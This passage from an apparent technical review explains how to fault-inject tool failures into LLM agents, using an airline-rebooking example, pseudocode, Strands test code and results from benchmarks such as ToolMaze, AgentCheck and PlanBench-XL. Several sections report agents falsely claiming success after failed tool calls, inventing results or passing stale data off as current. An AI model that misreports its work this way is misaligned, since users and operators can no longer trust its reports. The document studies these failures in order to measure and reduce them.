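Gupta tested the idea only on a small scale, running 20 tasks twice each on two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two agent designs. The total was 1,280 runs, including a side experiment on types of fault. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and to 84.0% with rewording and faults combined.

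The drop under rewording is fairly clear, but the effect of faults is not. One chart shows a drop of 7.5 to 10 percentage points with faults at λ = 0.2, depending on the agent design. In the side experiment, agents facing a mix of faults at the same level succeeded in 96.25% of runs, less than a point below the fault-free figure. Gupta also names rate limits as the most damaging fault, but the evidence is five failures in 80 runs, compared with three in 80 for the mix. With only two repetitions, the surface also covers very little of the k dimension.

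### Noise tuned to do damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, worked on a larger scale and deliberately made conditions hard. From logs of real interactions, they identified five kinds of user noise, such as contradictory instructions and changes of topic, and five kinds of tool noise, such as failed calls, truncated data and false information. They had a language model generate the noise and adjusted its instructions to reduce a reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. The reference agent was a strong model such as OpenAI's o3. They then froze the instructions and used them to test every model.

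Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, apparently in relative terms. On the customer-service tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the mean success rate was 0.64 without noise, 0.56 with user noise and 0.42 with tool noise. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise at the start or end.

This is nearly the opposite of the Princeton result, where wording mattered but tool faults hardly did. The choice of faults probably explains much of the difference. The Princeton injector cleared most of its faults before they reached the agent, while Wang and colleagues selected theirs for the harm they caused. Because of that selection, Wang and colleagues' figures can't go straight into the weighted sum. They are estimates of how often agents fail under difficult noise, and an airline's everyday noise may be milder.

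The results are more useful for comparing models, and their ranking changed when tool noise was added. Qwen3-Max with reasoning switched on had the highest success rate on *τ²-Bench* without noise, at 0.87 compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.2. With tool noise, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, at 0.61, and Qwen3-Max fell to 0.56.

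## How to design and run a fault-injection experiment

Results like these depend heavily on which faults the tester injects. The tester has to decide what should go wrong, where, when and for how long, and each decision limits what the results can show.

### One timeout, from baseline to comparison

Suppose the airline's developers want to know what the assistant does when the flight search times out once. They use the same task as before, moving a customer from Tuesday's Boston to Chicago flight to Wednesday's 13:40 departure. With invented numbers, the experiment might go like this:

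1. Run the task 50 times with the injector in place but inactive. In 48 of these baseline runs, the customer ends up on the 13:40 flight with a single charge of $25.
2. Write down the expected response. The assistant should search again, carry on as usual, and never offer a flight that no search returned.
3. Choose one fault: the flight search times out.
4. Place it on the first search of the run.
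5. Set its duration to one call, so that a second search works.
6. Run the task another 50 times in a sandbox. The booking database is a copy that the tester restores before each run, and the email tool stores messages instead of sending them.
7. Record the trace of every run, with a mark on the call that timed out.
8. Check the final state of the database for the right flight, the right charge and no other changes. Then compare the assistant's last message with it.
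9. Compare the two sets of runs. If 35 of the 50 faulted runs pass, success has fallen from 96% to 70%. The drop is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 40.

About two of the 15 failures would probably have happened even without the timeout. The traces show how each run failed, for example whether the assistant gave up after the error or made up a flight.

A single clean run per task is a poor baseline because an agent's results can vary even without faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks for a total of 1,920 trials, most of them with one injected fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Among the injected faults, only the removal of a tool reduced agreement with a clean run clearly below that level, to 39.9%. Agreement after timeouts, renamed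 parameters and corrupted values stayed within the ordinary variation between clean runs. A tester with one clean run per task and no measure of that variation would have blamed the faults for many differences they didn't cause.

The team has to write down the expected response before the faulted runs, because almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards. AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance*, a page of Amazon's guidance for cloud customers, recommends that teams document acceptance criteria for each failure scenario, including the expected fallback and recovery time, and run fault-injection experiments at least monthly. The criteria depend on how long the fault lasts. If the search stays down for the whole run, nobody can rebook the customer properly, so the correct outcome is an unchanged Tuesday booking and an honest message. A check that still looks for the 13:40 flight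 would wrongly fail an assistant that produced this outcome.

Traces are easier to compare when the faulted run has the same structure as the baseline. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records each model call, tool call and message as a separate entry. When the tool injects a fault, it adds the fault's type and the rule that triggered it to the affected call's entry. A developer can then compare the two traces to look for the first step at which they differ.

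### An injector between agent and tools

The injector for this experiment is a small function that replaces the program's usual way of calling a tool:

```
plan  = {tool: "search_flights", form: "timeout", first: 1, length: 1}
count = 0                                   # reset before every run

function call_tool(tool, args):
    active = false
    if plan is not empty and tool == plan.tool:
        count  = count + 1
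        active = plan.first <= count < plan.first + plan.length

    if active and plan.form == "timeout":
        result = error("request timed out")     # the real tool never runs
    else:
        result = run_real_tool(tool, args)
        if active and plan.form == "wrong value":
            result = alter(result)              # same shape, different content

    log(tool, args, result, active)
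    return result
```

An empty plan gives the baseline, so clean and faulted runs use the same code. An infinite length makes the fault permanent. The order of the lines matters because if the function ran the change tool before returning the timeout, the booking would change despite the error message, which is a different fault. This version doesn't test the pipeline's own time limits, because it returns the error immediately, while a real timeout might take a minute.

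With live tools, fares and free seats may change between the clean run and the faulted one. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) avoids this by recording every tool response in a clean MCP run, then replaying the responses with exactly one changed. After the developer modifies the agent, a third run repeats the fault and shows whether the failed checks now pass. On the weakest of five agents, which used a Llama model, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 scenarios to 10 in 10.

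Replay has no recorded response for a call that the agent makes after the fault but never made in the clean run, so that call goes to the live tool. Replay also doesn't remove the model's own randomness. Mazumder and Lia re-ran 36 scenarios, got identical verdicts, and concluded that any difference between two runs is due to the fault. That may be true of pass/fail checks on their scenarios, but Kraishan's figure of 63.3% is a reason not to assume it for long tasks.

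### Location and form

An injector at the tool interface, like the one above, tests how the model responds to tool faults, but it can't find bugs inside the tool.

At the model interface, the injector might return a rate-limit error instead of the model's reply. Because the model writes nothing in that case, the run tests whether the surrounding program waits and retries, crashes, or loses the conversation. It doesn't test how the model handles bad tool results.

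In pipelines with several agents, the injector can also delay, drop or shorten the messages between them. Seyedghorban and colleagues added a one-second delay to a single message or model call. In a two-agent demonstration, the run took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger pipeline in which agents write software together, the average increase was 48 seconds with a delayed model call and 59 seconds with a delayed message. The median increases were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few long runs account for much of the average. Agents also take different paths from run to run without any fault, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra time.

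The form of the fault determines which reactions a run can show.

| Form | Example in the flight search | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A correct reply arrives after 30 seconds | Time limits that are too short; duplicate calls | Handling of bad content |
| Error | "Service unavailable" | Whether the agent retries, finds another route or reports the problem | Whether it would catch a problem without an error message |
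| Malformed result | The departure time arrives as a list instead of text | Whether the code or the model rejects the wrong format | Handling of wrong content in the right format |
| Wrong value | The 11:15 flight appears as 13:40 | Whether anything in the pipeline checks the value | What the agent does once it knows of a fault |
| Missing result | An empty list, or no reply at all | Whether the agent takes a lost result to mean "no flights"; whether it waits forever | Handling of a result that is wrong but complete |

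### Duration and placement

An assistant that always repeats a failed call would look excellent in the experiment above, where the fault clears after one call. If the search stayed down, the assistant would keep repeating the call without success. An assistant that always gives up at the first error would look bad in the first case and good in the second. A tester who uses only one duration can't distinguish good judgement from a habit that happens to suit the fault. For this reason, the benchmark ToolMaze includes both transient and permanent faults. Intermittent faults are harder to test, because the agent may happen to make its calls only when the tool is working.

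Injecting a fault at a fixed position lets the experimenter test a precise question, such as what happens when the first search fails, and makes runs easy to compare. But the agent may never make the chosen call. Kraishan scheduled each fault for the first suitable call after a set step. Timeouts took effect in 99% of trials, but removing a tool took effect in only 71% and renaming a parameter in 74%, because each of those faults depended on the agent calling one particular tool. Kraishan left 226 trials out of the analysis because the fault never took effect.

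Placing faults at random tests positions that a tester wouldn't have thought of. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), every eligible tool step has the same probability of a fault, from 0 to 0.5 depending on the experiment. Longer tasks therefore tend to have more faults. At a probability of 0.1, a task with three tool steps has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has a 65% chance. A tester who compares the two may mistake the longer task's greater exposure to faults for greater fragility. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, reproduces the same fault schedule in each run, and the study uses one set of seeds for all the methods it compares.

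The effect of a fault can depend on when in a run it occurs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped messages in multi-agent pipelines. On website administration tasks, a single-chain pipeline using a DeepSeek model still succeeded in 72% of runs after losing a tool result, but it never succeeded after losing the evidence that one agent hands to the next for checking. Traces from 110 runs of this pipeline and a similar one show that the agents obtained another table of results after losing a tool result in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which they didn't obtain another table failed. By the time of the evidence handoff, the agents had finished calling tools, so they couldn't replace the lost message.

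### When to combine faults

The airline assistant has four tools, and with five forms of fault per tool there are 20 single faults. These form 150 pairs that affect two different tools, even before any choice of duration or position. Single faults are worth testing first because their results are needed to interpret the pairs. If a search timeout alone makes 10% of runs fail and an error in the change tool alone makes 20% fail, the two together should make 28% fail if their effects are independent. A much higher figure would mean that one fault makes the other worse.

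Two kinds of fault pair seem worth testing. In the first, the faults share a cause. For example, if the search and change tools run on the same server, they will often fail together. In the second, one tool is the fallback for the other, as when the assistant reads the reservation to find out whether a change went through. The project page of AgentChaos, a tool that tampers with replies from model providers, lists losses of up to 62% with persistent faults and up to 86% with combined content faults. Typical losses may be much smaller than these maximums.

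### MCP-Injector and its fault mix

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCP-Injector, a program that sits on the MCP connection between an agent and its tools. It has six fault operators and a seventh setting that passes every call through unchanged.

| Operator | What it does to a tool call | Share of the fault mix |
|---|---|---|
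| Minor mistake | Slightly alters about 8% of the words in the result | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Converts the result to a type that the tool's description rules out | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Holds the result back for 30 seconds | 1.5% |
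| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |

The shares come from public bug reports. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP tools and, after filtering, had GPT-4o classify 57,240 threads by type of failure and persistence. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads and mostly agreed with each other. About three-quarters of the threads did not describe a failure, and the final mix is based on the 13,824 with usable labels for both type and persistence.

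Of these, 91.3% described permanent faults, 8.0% intermittent ones and 0.75% transient ones. Real services probably don't fail in these proportions, because developers are more likely to report a tool that fails on every call than one that times out once and then works. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the mix a stress profile. This profile gives the relative frequency of problems among bug reports, so it can't supply the fault rates for the weighted sum in the previous section.

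The injector shifts the balance even further. It draws a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool. An intermittent fault affects each call with a probability of at most 10%, and the typical faulted run made only two calls. Of the 1,905 faults that took effect, only nine were transient or intermittent. In most faulted runs, the same fault therefore affected every tool call, which often makes the task impossible to complete, however sensibly the agent reacts.

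### The 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, where the number is the approximate size in billions of parameters. They combined each model with three agent programs: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain, and a planner from the benchmark MCP-Bench that draws up a new list of tool calls in each round. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under three conditions:

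2 models × 3 programs × 25 tasks × 3 repetitions × 3 conditions = 1,350 runs

The experiment compared runs with no injector, runs with an injector that passed everything through, and runs with an injector that applied the fault mix. The pass-through control was needed because an extra program on the connection could itself slow or garble calls. Scores with and without the inactive injector were similar, and none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. One combination of model and program scored slightly lower on all three measures, so a small effect is possible there. Comparing the pass-through runs with the faulted runs isolates the effect of the faults.

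GPT-4o mini graded each completed run five times on a scale of 0 to 10, and the median grade was the run's score. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. A run counted as complete if the agent finished without crashing and within the limits on time and steps. By that measure, 88% to 97% of the faulted runs still completed, depending on the model and program, compared with 95% to 100% in the pass-through condition, so an operator who monitored only completion would have noticed very little.

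In 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, the agent never encountered a fault, either because it called no tool or because the intermittent fault never took effect. Those runs scored slightly below their controls, at 6.93 compared with 7.61. In the runs where the agent did encounter a fault, the score fell from 8.15 to 2.72.

The grading makes it hard to separate bad behaviour from bad luck. In one run, the agent explained that it couldn't use a map search and offered another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent calculated unit conversions from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. The 60% drop measures how much useful work the agents lost, which matters to a business, but not how well they handled the faults.

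The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score under faults. The estimated difference in that share was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a sizeable advantage. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". The larger model also completed fewer faulted runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but about half of that gap was present without faults. Its answers in the faulted runs it completed scored slightly higher (3.68 compared with 3.26).

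The choice of agent program may matter more. LangChain lost the least, and the other two programs lost nearly a point more, though both estimates are borderline statistically significant. The MCP-Bench planner also made many more calls and encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the OpenAI program. After a fault, the planner called a different tool next 68% of the time, whereas LangChain and the OpenAI program stopped calling tools and wrote an answer in 44% and 49% of cases. Only the planner recorded its reasoning, and in the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. It usually attributed the fault to the format of its own request and tried a variation. In one run, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

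These results all come from two models of one family, both far weaker than the best current ones. The 25 tasks each used a single tool server and were easy when the tools worked. The effect also varied between tasks. Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion and by 97% on a task that needed live data about games, so a different set of 25 tasks could have produced a very different average.

### The same steps in Strands

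Developers don't have to write their own injector. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS, includes chaos testing in its evaluation package, and AWS's *strands-agents-evals 1.12.1* (2026), released on 24 November, still has it. Adapted from the documentation, the test cases for the airline assistant would look like this:

```python
cases = ChaosCase.expand(
    [Case(name="rebook",
          input="Move my Tuesday flight to Wednesday afternoon.")],
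    {"search_timeout":
         {"tool_effects": {"search_flights": [Timeout()]}},
     "search_cut_short":
         {"tool_effects": {"search_flights": [TruncateFields(max_length=10)]}}},
    include_no_effect_baseline=True,
)
```

The experiment has three cases: the task with a timeout, the task with shortened text in the search results, and the task with no fault, which is the baseline. The developer adds `ChaosPlugin` to the agent, and it intercepts the calls in all three cases, so the baseline runs through the same code as the other two. Four of the tool effects cancel the call and return an error. Three others let the tool run and then shorten, remove or corrupt parts of its result. Further effects replace the model's own answer with a refusal, a blank response or broken data, to test the software that receives it. A tool simulator can stand in for the real booking system.

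None of the documented effects lets a developer set how long a fault lasts or at which call it begins. A developer who wants the search to fail once and then recover, as in the experiment above, would have to write that effect. The documentation shows how to vary severity by running one task at eight levels of corruption, from 0 to 100%, to find where the agent stops coping. It also recommends starting with one faulty tool before combining several, and comparing how much text the model processes with and without faults, since a sharp rise suggests endless retries.

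For the final check, Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators* describes `StateEquals`, which compares a named part of the final state with an expected value, without using a model as judge. The developer can set that value for each case, such as an unchanged booking for the case where the search is permanently broken. Three other evaluators use a model to grade how clearly the agent reported the failure, how much of the task it completed and how well it tried to recover. Two of them give 0.5 both for a mediocre response and when no failure occurred, so the documentation advises reading the stated reason as well.

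Checking only the answer's text can be misleading. In the worked example in Strands Agents' *Reduced cost, better isolation, and more resilience*, the agent must find the Pokémon with the highest attack score among those that can learn two particular moves. The example tests a baseline and three faults, and any answer that contains the name "Rampardos" passes. An agent whose lookup tool is down could pass by reading the same data files through its command line, which would be a real recovery, or by recalling the answer from its training. Only the trace would show which it did.

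## Explicit faults and silent faults

When the flight search times out, the airline assistant receives an error message and has three reasonable responses. It can search again, which works if the fault is transient. It can work around the fault, such as by using another tool to find flights. If neither works, it should stop, leave the Tuesday booking unchanged and tell the customer why.

Now suppose the customer asks for Wednesday and the search returns Thursday's flights. The result has the usual fares and free seats, and one of the flights leaves at 13:40. A second search might fix the problem, but the assistant will only try one if it notices the date. An assistant that handles every timeout perfectly can still book the wrong day. Roughly,

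chance of recovery = (chance of noticing the fault) × (chance of responding well once it is noticed)

With an explicit fault, the chance of noticing is close to 1, so a test with timeouts measures almost nothing but the response.

### How ToolMaze works

The benchmark ToolMaze varies how visible a fault is and how long it lasts. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (*When Tools Fail*, 2026) built it from 270 simulated tools that look up their answers in fixed tables. Each task starts as a graph in which every node is a tool call and every arrow shows that one call needs the output of another. A program lists all the valid routes through the graph, and a language model turns the graph into a user's request. A separate model reconstructs the graph from the request alone, and the team discarded any task where the reconstructed graph didn't match the original.

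There are 100 tasks at each of four levels.

| Level | Ways to complete the task | Average length in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A single chain with no alternatives | 5.3 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute, such as an equivalent tool | 5.8 |
| C3 | One sequence of tools can replace another sequence | 6.7 |
| C4 | Several such choices in the same task | 11.0 |

Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four fault classes, which makes 2,000 test cases. An explicit transient fault might return "Service Temporarily Unavailable" on the first call to a tool, while an explicit permanent fault might return "Tool Permanently Removed" on every call. These messages make it easier to choose between retrying and rerouting than it often is in practice, since a real timeout doesn't indicate how long the problem will last.

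For its silent faults, ToolMaze used a language model to write nine kinds of corrupted results, including a negative price, the weather in Tokyo for a question about Beijing, and a completed booking without a confirmation number. The model's instructions required each one to be detectable "by common sense or basic logic WITHOUT external verification". ToolMaze therefore tests fairly easy silent faults and would exclude a stale but believable departure time.

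The faults occur at fixed points. If a step has several possible tools, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others then work normally. An agent can't avoid the fault by happening to pick a different tool, and every model receives the same faulty response.

Zhu and colleagues use three measures, including a success rate and a recovery rate. The success rate counts runs in which the agent responded correctly: it retried after a transient fault, switched to another route after a permanent one, or stopped and reported the failure if there was no other route. Giving credit for stopping avoids a problem that *Fabrication After Tool Failure* identifies in most tool-use benchmarks, which mark both an invented result and an honest report of failure as wrong answers. Among runs in which the agent encountered the fault, the recovery rate is the share in which it handled the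 fault properly, even if the task later failed for another reason.

The third measure, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. If c is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response onwards, and c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, then

cost = 1 − c*/max(c, c*) for a successful run, and 1 for a failed run

If an agent makes eight calls where five would do, 37.5% of its calls are unnecessary. The average of this share counts runs that never reached the fault as zero, which makes agents that fail early look more efficient. With silent transient faults, the average is 66% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both succeed about 6% of the time.

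### Nine models, with and without a warning

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with a standard prompt, which does not mention faults, and with a warning prompt, which says that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The table gives success rates for five of the models, in percent, with the standard prompt before each arrow and the warning prompt after it. The fault-free column uses the standard prompt.

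| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
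| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.00 | 42.25 → 48.75 | 18.75 → 24.00 | 3.25 → 9.50 | 2.25 → 6.00 |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77% to about 6% under either kind of silent fault, and none of these five models scored above 12%. Explicit transient faults lowered scores far less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score barely dropped.

Permanent faults were hard to work around even when they produced an error message. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 68% of C2 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, but only 38% of C3 tasks and 28% of C4 tasks. It could often swap one tool for another, but had more trouble replacing a whole sequence.

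At C1, where the only correct response to a permanent fault is to stop, all nine models scored between 1% and 9% with an explicit fault. They almost certainly saw the error message, so the low scores must come from what they did next. The standard prompt includes an instruction to complete every sub-task but none to stop when a tool breaks, yet an agent that carries on fails the benchmark. In one of the paper's examples of a silent fault, the agent recognised that the data was corrupt, called the next tool anyway and failed the task. Some of the collapse in scores under silent faults is therefore due to agents breaking a rule that was not in their prompt.

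The warning supplies that rule by telling the agent to check that fields are present, values are reasonable and types are correct. It also mentions that other combinations of tools may work and specifies when to stop and report. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on silent transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regained almost all the performance it had lost to explicit transient faults, probably because it retried more often.

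These gains are in tension with the abstract's claim that replanning is a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting". The discussion inside the paper is more careful and calls the warning a partial remedy, which fits the results. Gemini's 43% is still far below its fault-free 71%, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B only reached 9.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve at all on silent transient faults. A warning seems to help most when the model can already spot the inconsistency once it looks.

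The warning might work less well outside the benchmark, because missing fields and unreasonable values are among the faults that ToolMaze injects. It may also make agents reject good results. The experiment didn't measure how often this would happen because, by the paper's description, only runs with faults used the warning.

The recovery rates give a rough idea of how much of the problem is failing to notice faults. With the warning, agents recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient faults and 28% of silent transient ones. If they respond equally well to any fault they notice, they noticed about a third of the silent transient faults (28/81). The same calculation for permanent faults gives a little under half.

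Zhu and colleagues also conclude that fault tolerance improves much more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion does. Each tenfold increase in size came with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in fault-free success but only 4.9 points in recovery rate. This is weak evidence about scale, because the calculation uses six open models from four developers, and the models differ in much more than size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The old scores are a poor guide to how the new models would do, because one paragraph of instructions changed the results so much.

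Instructions can also change what an agent tells the user after a failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) fixed the failed tool result in advance so that only the agent's report could vary. Across six models, agents falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline instructions. An instruction to be transparent lowered that to 9.3%, and a structured "evidence contract" to 0.8%.

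### Reporting an error and questioning a result

ToolMaze requires an agent to find a way around a fault, while AgentCheck, the record-and-replay tool from the previous section, mostly checks whether the agent was honest about the fault. An agent passes a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't make up an answer. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents on 40 scenarios with execution faults (timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields) and 40 with data-quality faults (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results).

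| Agent | Execution faults passed, of 40 | Data-quality faults passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calling | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

Overall, the agents passed 92% of the execution scenarios and 47.5% of the data-quality ones. In one stale-data scenario, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, with the year in a separate field. Three of the agents presented the figure as current. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, looked further and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

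DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 39 out of 40 in AgentCheck and 35% on ToolMaze's explicit permanent faults, but the two scores measure different things. An agent can pass AgentCheck by admitting that a search is broken, while most ToolMaze tasks also require it to finish the job another way. Which score matters more to an airline depends on whether it cares more about honest assistants or rebooked passengers.

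The gap between the two kinds of fault may be partly due to where the scenarios came from. Most of the execution scenarios come from an existing benchmark, while Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data-quality ones themselves. They ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. The gap is large, though, and appears in all five agents.

### What happens to a wrong value

A silently wrong value can do more harm if the agent feeds it into later calls. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools. The agent doesn't see the whole library and has to search it for tools that might help. In the fault condition, the search replaces some of the tools the agent needs with tools that return an error, silently return a wrong value, or look similar but have a different purpose. At least one working route to the answer always remains.

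The paper's headline result is that GPT-5.4's accuracy falls from 51.90% to 11.36%. The lower figure comes from the harshest condition, in which the only remaining route is the longest. When one route remained but it did not have to be the longest, GPT-5.4 scored around 30%. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as tasks get longer even when no tools are blocked, so part of the drop to 11.36% is probably due to the length of the detour rather than to broken tools.

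PlanBench-XL blocked the same tools in each of the three ways, and silent faults gave the lowest accuracy for all four models it compared. Similar-looking tools very rarely fooled the agents. Agents passed a silently wrong value on to a later call in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. The paper's example of such a value is a refund status of "tuna". No agent passed on an error message in this way, but the comparison is a little unfair because an error message is plainly not a refund status. PlanBench-XL also rejects calls that contain an untrusted value, which gives the agent a late hint that a real system might not give.

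When tools were blocked, the models failed in different ways. In 81% of its failures, GPT-5.4 said it couldn't find the answer, although a route to it still existed. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 72% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without progress in 85% of its failures. Accuracy scores count all these failures equally, but a customer would much rather hear that the assistant has given up than receive a confident wrong answer.

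More persistence did not help much. In one experiment, the researchers told an agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to stop with a wrong answer, which no real user could do. Most models gained less than five points.

### When the surprising value is right

An agent that questions every odd result would also make mistakes. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models accept a surprising value from a working tool. In 750 of the 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers from training, such as an unexpected share price, and the correct response is to report the tool's value. The other 250 tasks need no tool. Soni distinguishes four kinds of error, shown here with the rates for three of the 19 models.

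| Misuse | What the agent does | Grok 4.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Answers without making a call it needed | 11.8% | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| Result-Ignore | Makes the call but doesn't use the result | 1.7% | 4.4% | 30.4% |
| Output-Fabrication | Adds details that the tool didn't return | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Calls a tool for a question that needs none | 0.8% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

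The first three rates are shares of the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last is a share of the other 250. Grok 4.3 had the best overall result, with 86% of the tool tasks free of misuse. Its main weakness, as with most of the models, was not calling the tool at all. Fabrication rates were under 2.5% for every model, compared with up to 38% in earlier experiments with partial data. The tools in Soni's test always returned a complete answer, so the models had no missing data to invent.

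An instruction to distrust surprising results would probably raise an agent's score on ToolMaze and lower it on ToolFailBench. A sensible agent would give more weight to some contradictions than to others. Something is wrong if a result conflicts with the request, with itself or with another result from the same run, but if it conflicts only with the model's memory, the memory may be out of date. This distinction is imperfect because some of ToolMaze's faults, such as a result that puts Beijing in the wrong time zone, contradict only general knowledge.

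### Silent faults that nobody injected

All of these experiments used invented faults. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for silent faults in unmodified tools. It examined 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. A language model read each database's documentation and code, listed places where information might get lost, and wrote queries to test them. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures.

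Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces (APIs) and 25 in the wrappers, the thin layers of code that connect an interface to the agent. For instance, a website about antimicrobial peptides shows how likely each one is to kill microbes, but its API omits those figures. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. In both cases the calls succeed, and the agent has no sign that data is missing. In simple tests, the agent usually told the user about explicit failures such as a refused login, but often did not report that a result might have been cut short.

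Retrying would not help with faults like these, because the field will be missing every time. A comparable fault in the airline assistant would be a search tool that returns only the first ten flights. The assistant would tell customers there are no flights after 15:00, and no test that compares the tool's output with the assistant's answer would find the mistake.

Singh and colleagues chose the 15 databases because their documentation already suggested problems, and wrote the queries to expose those problems. They state that the proportions are not representative, so the 91 failures in 198 cases (46%) cannot be used to estimate how often a user of scientific tools would encounter a silent fault. The audit does show that silent faults exist in ordinary tools and where they tend to arise.

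### When nothing contradicts the wrong value

One might object that tests with silent faults blame the agent for missing errors that no agent could detect. In the stale-timetable example, the airline has moved the 13:40 flight to 11:15, but the search still returns 13:40. The search would return an identical result if the flight did leave at 13:40, so an agent that rejected the result when it was stale would also have to reject it whenever it was correct.

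The objection is correct, and probability theory makes it precise:

odds of a fault after seeing the result = odds before × (chance of this result with a fault) / (chance of this result without one)

If the result is equally likely with or without a fault, the fraction is 1 and the agent has learned nothing. Even after a suspicious result, a fault may still be unlikely. Suppose one search in 1,000 is faulty, and the agent sees something odd that is 100 times as likely with a fault as without. The odds of a fault rise from 1:999 to 100:999, which is still only about a 9% chance. Abandoning the booking on that evidence would be a mistake, but a second search takes little effort and is worth making.

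The objection applies to an injector that swaps one believable departure time for another, so a tester who uses such an injector needs to know whether any contradicting evidence reached the agent. It doesn't apply to the scores on ToolMaze, where every silent fault is supposed to be visible in the result itself, or to the agents that overlooked the year of the Indian census.

It also treats the evidence as fixed, but a developer can make the pipeline collect more. Each of the following checks makes some silent faults detectable.

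| Check | Silent fault it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with the request | Thursday's flights for a Wednesday search | A wrong departure time on the right day |
| Test ranges and internal consistency | A negative fare; "10 flights" above a list of two | A believable wrong fare |
| Read the time of the last update | A timetable that nobody has refreshed since yesterday | Fresh data that is wrong |
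| Compare the number of results with a stated total | A list cut off after ten flights | A total that leaves out the same flights |
| Repeat the call | A wrong value that appears only once | A permanent fault, which gives the same answer twice |
| Ask an independent source | The old 13:40 departure, if the live booking system has 11:15 | An error that both sources share |

Independence matters most in the last row. A second search tool that reads the same stale copy of the timetable would agree with the first and make the assistant more confident in a wrong time. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a call to a tool that charges a card could charge it twice.

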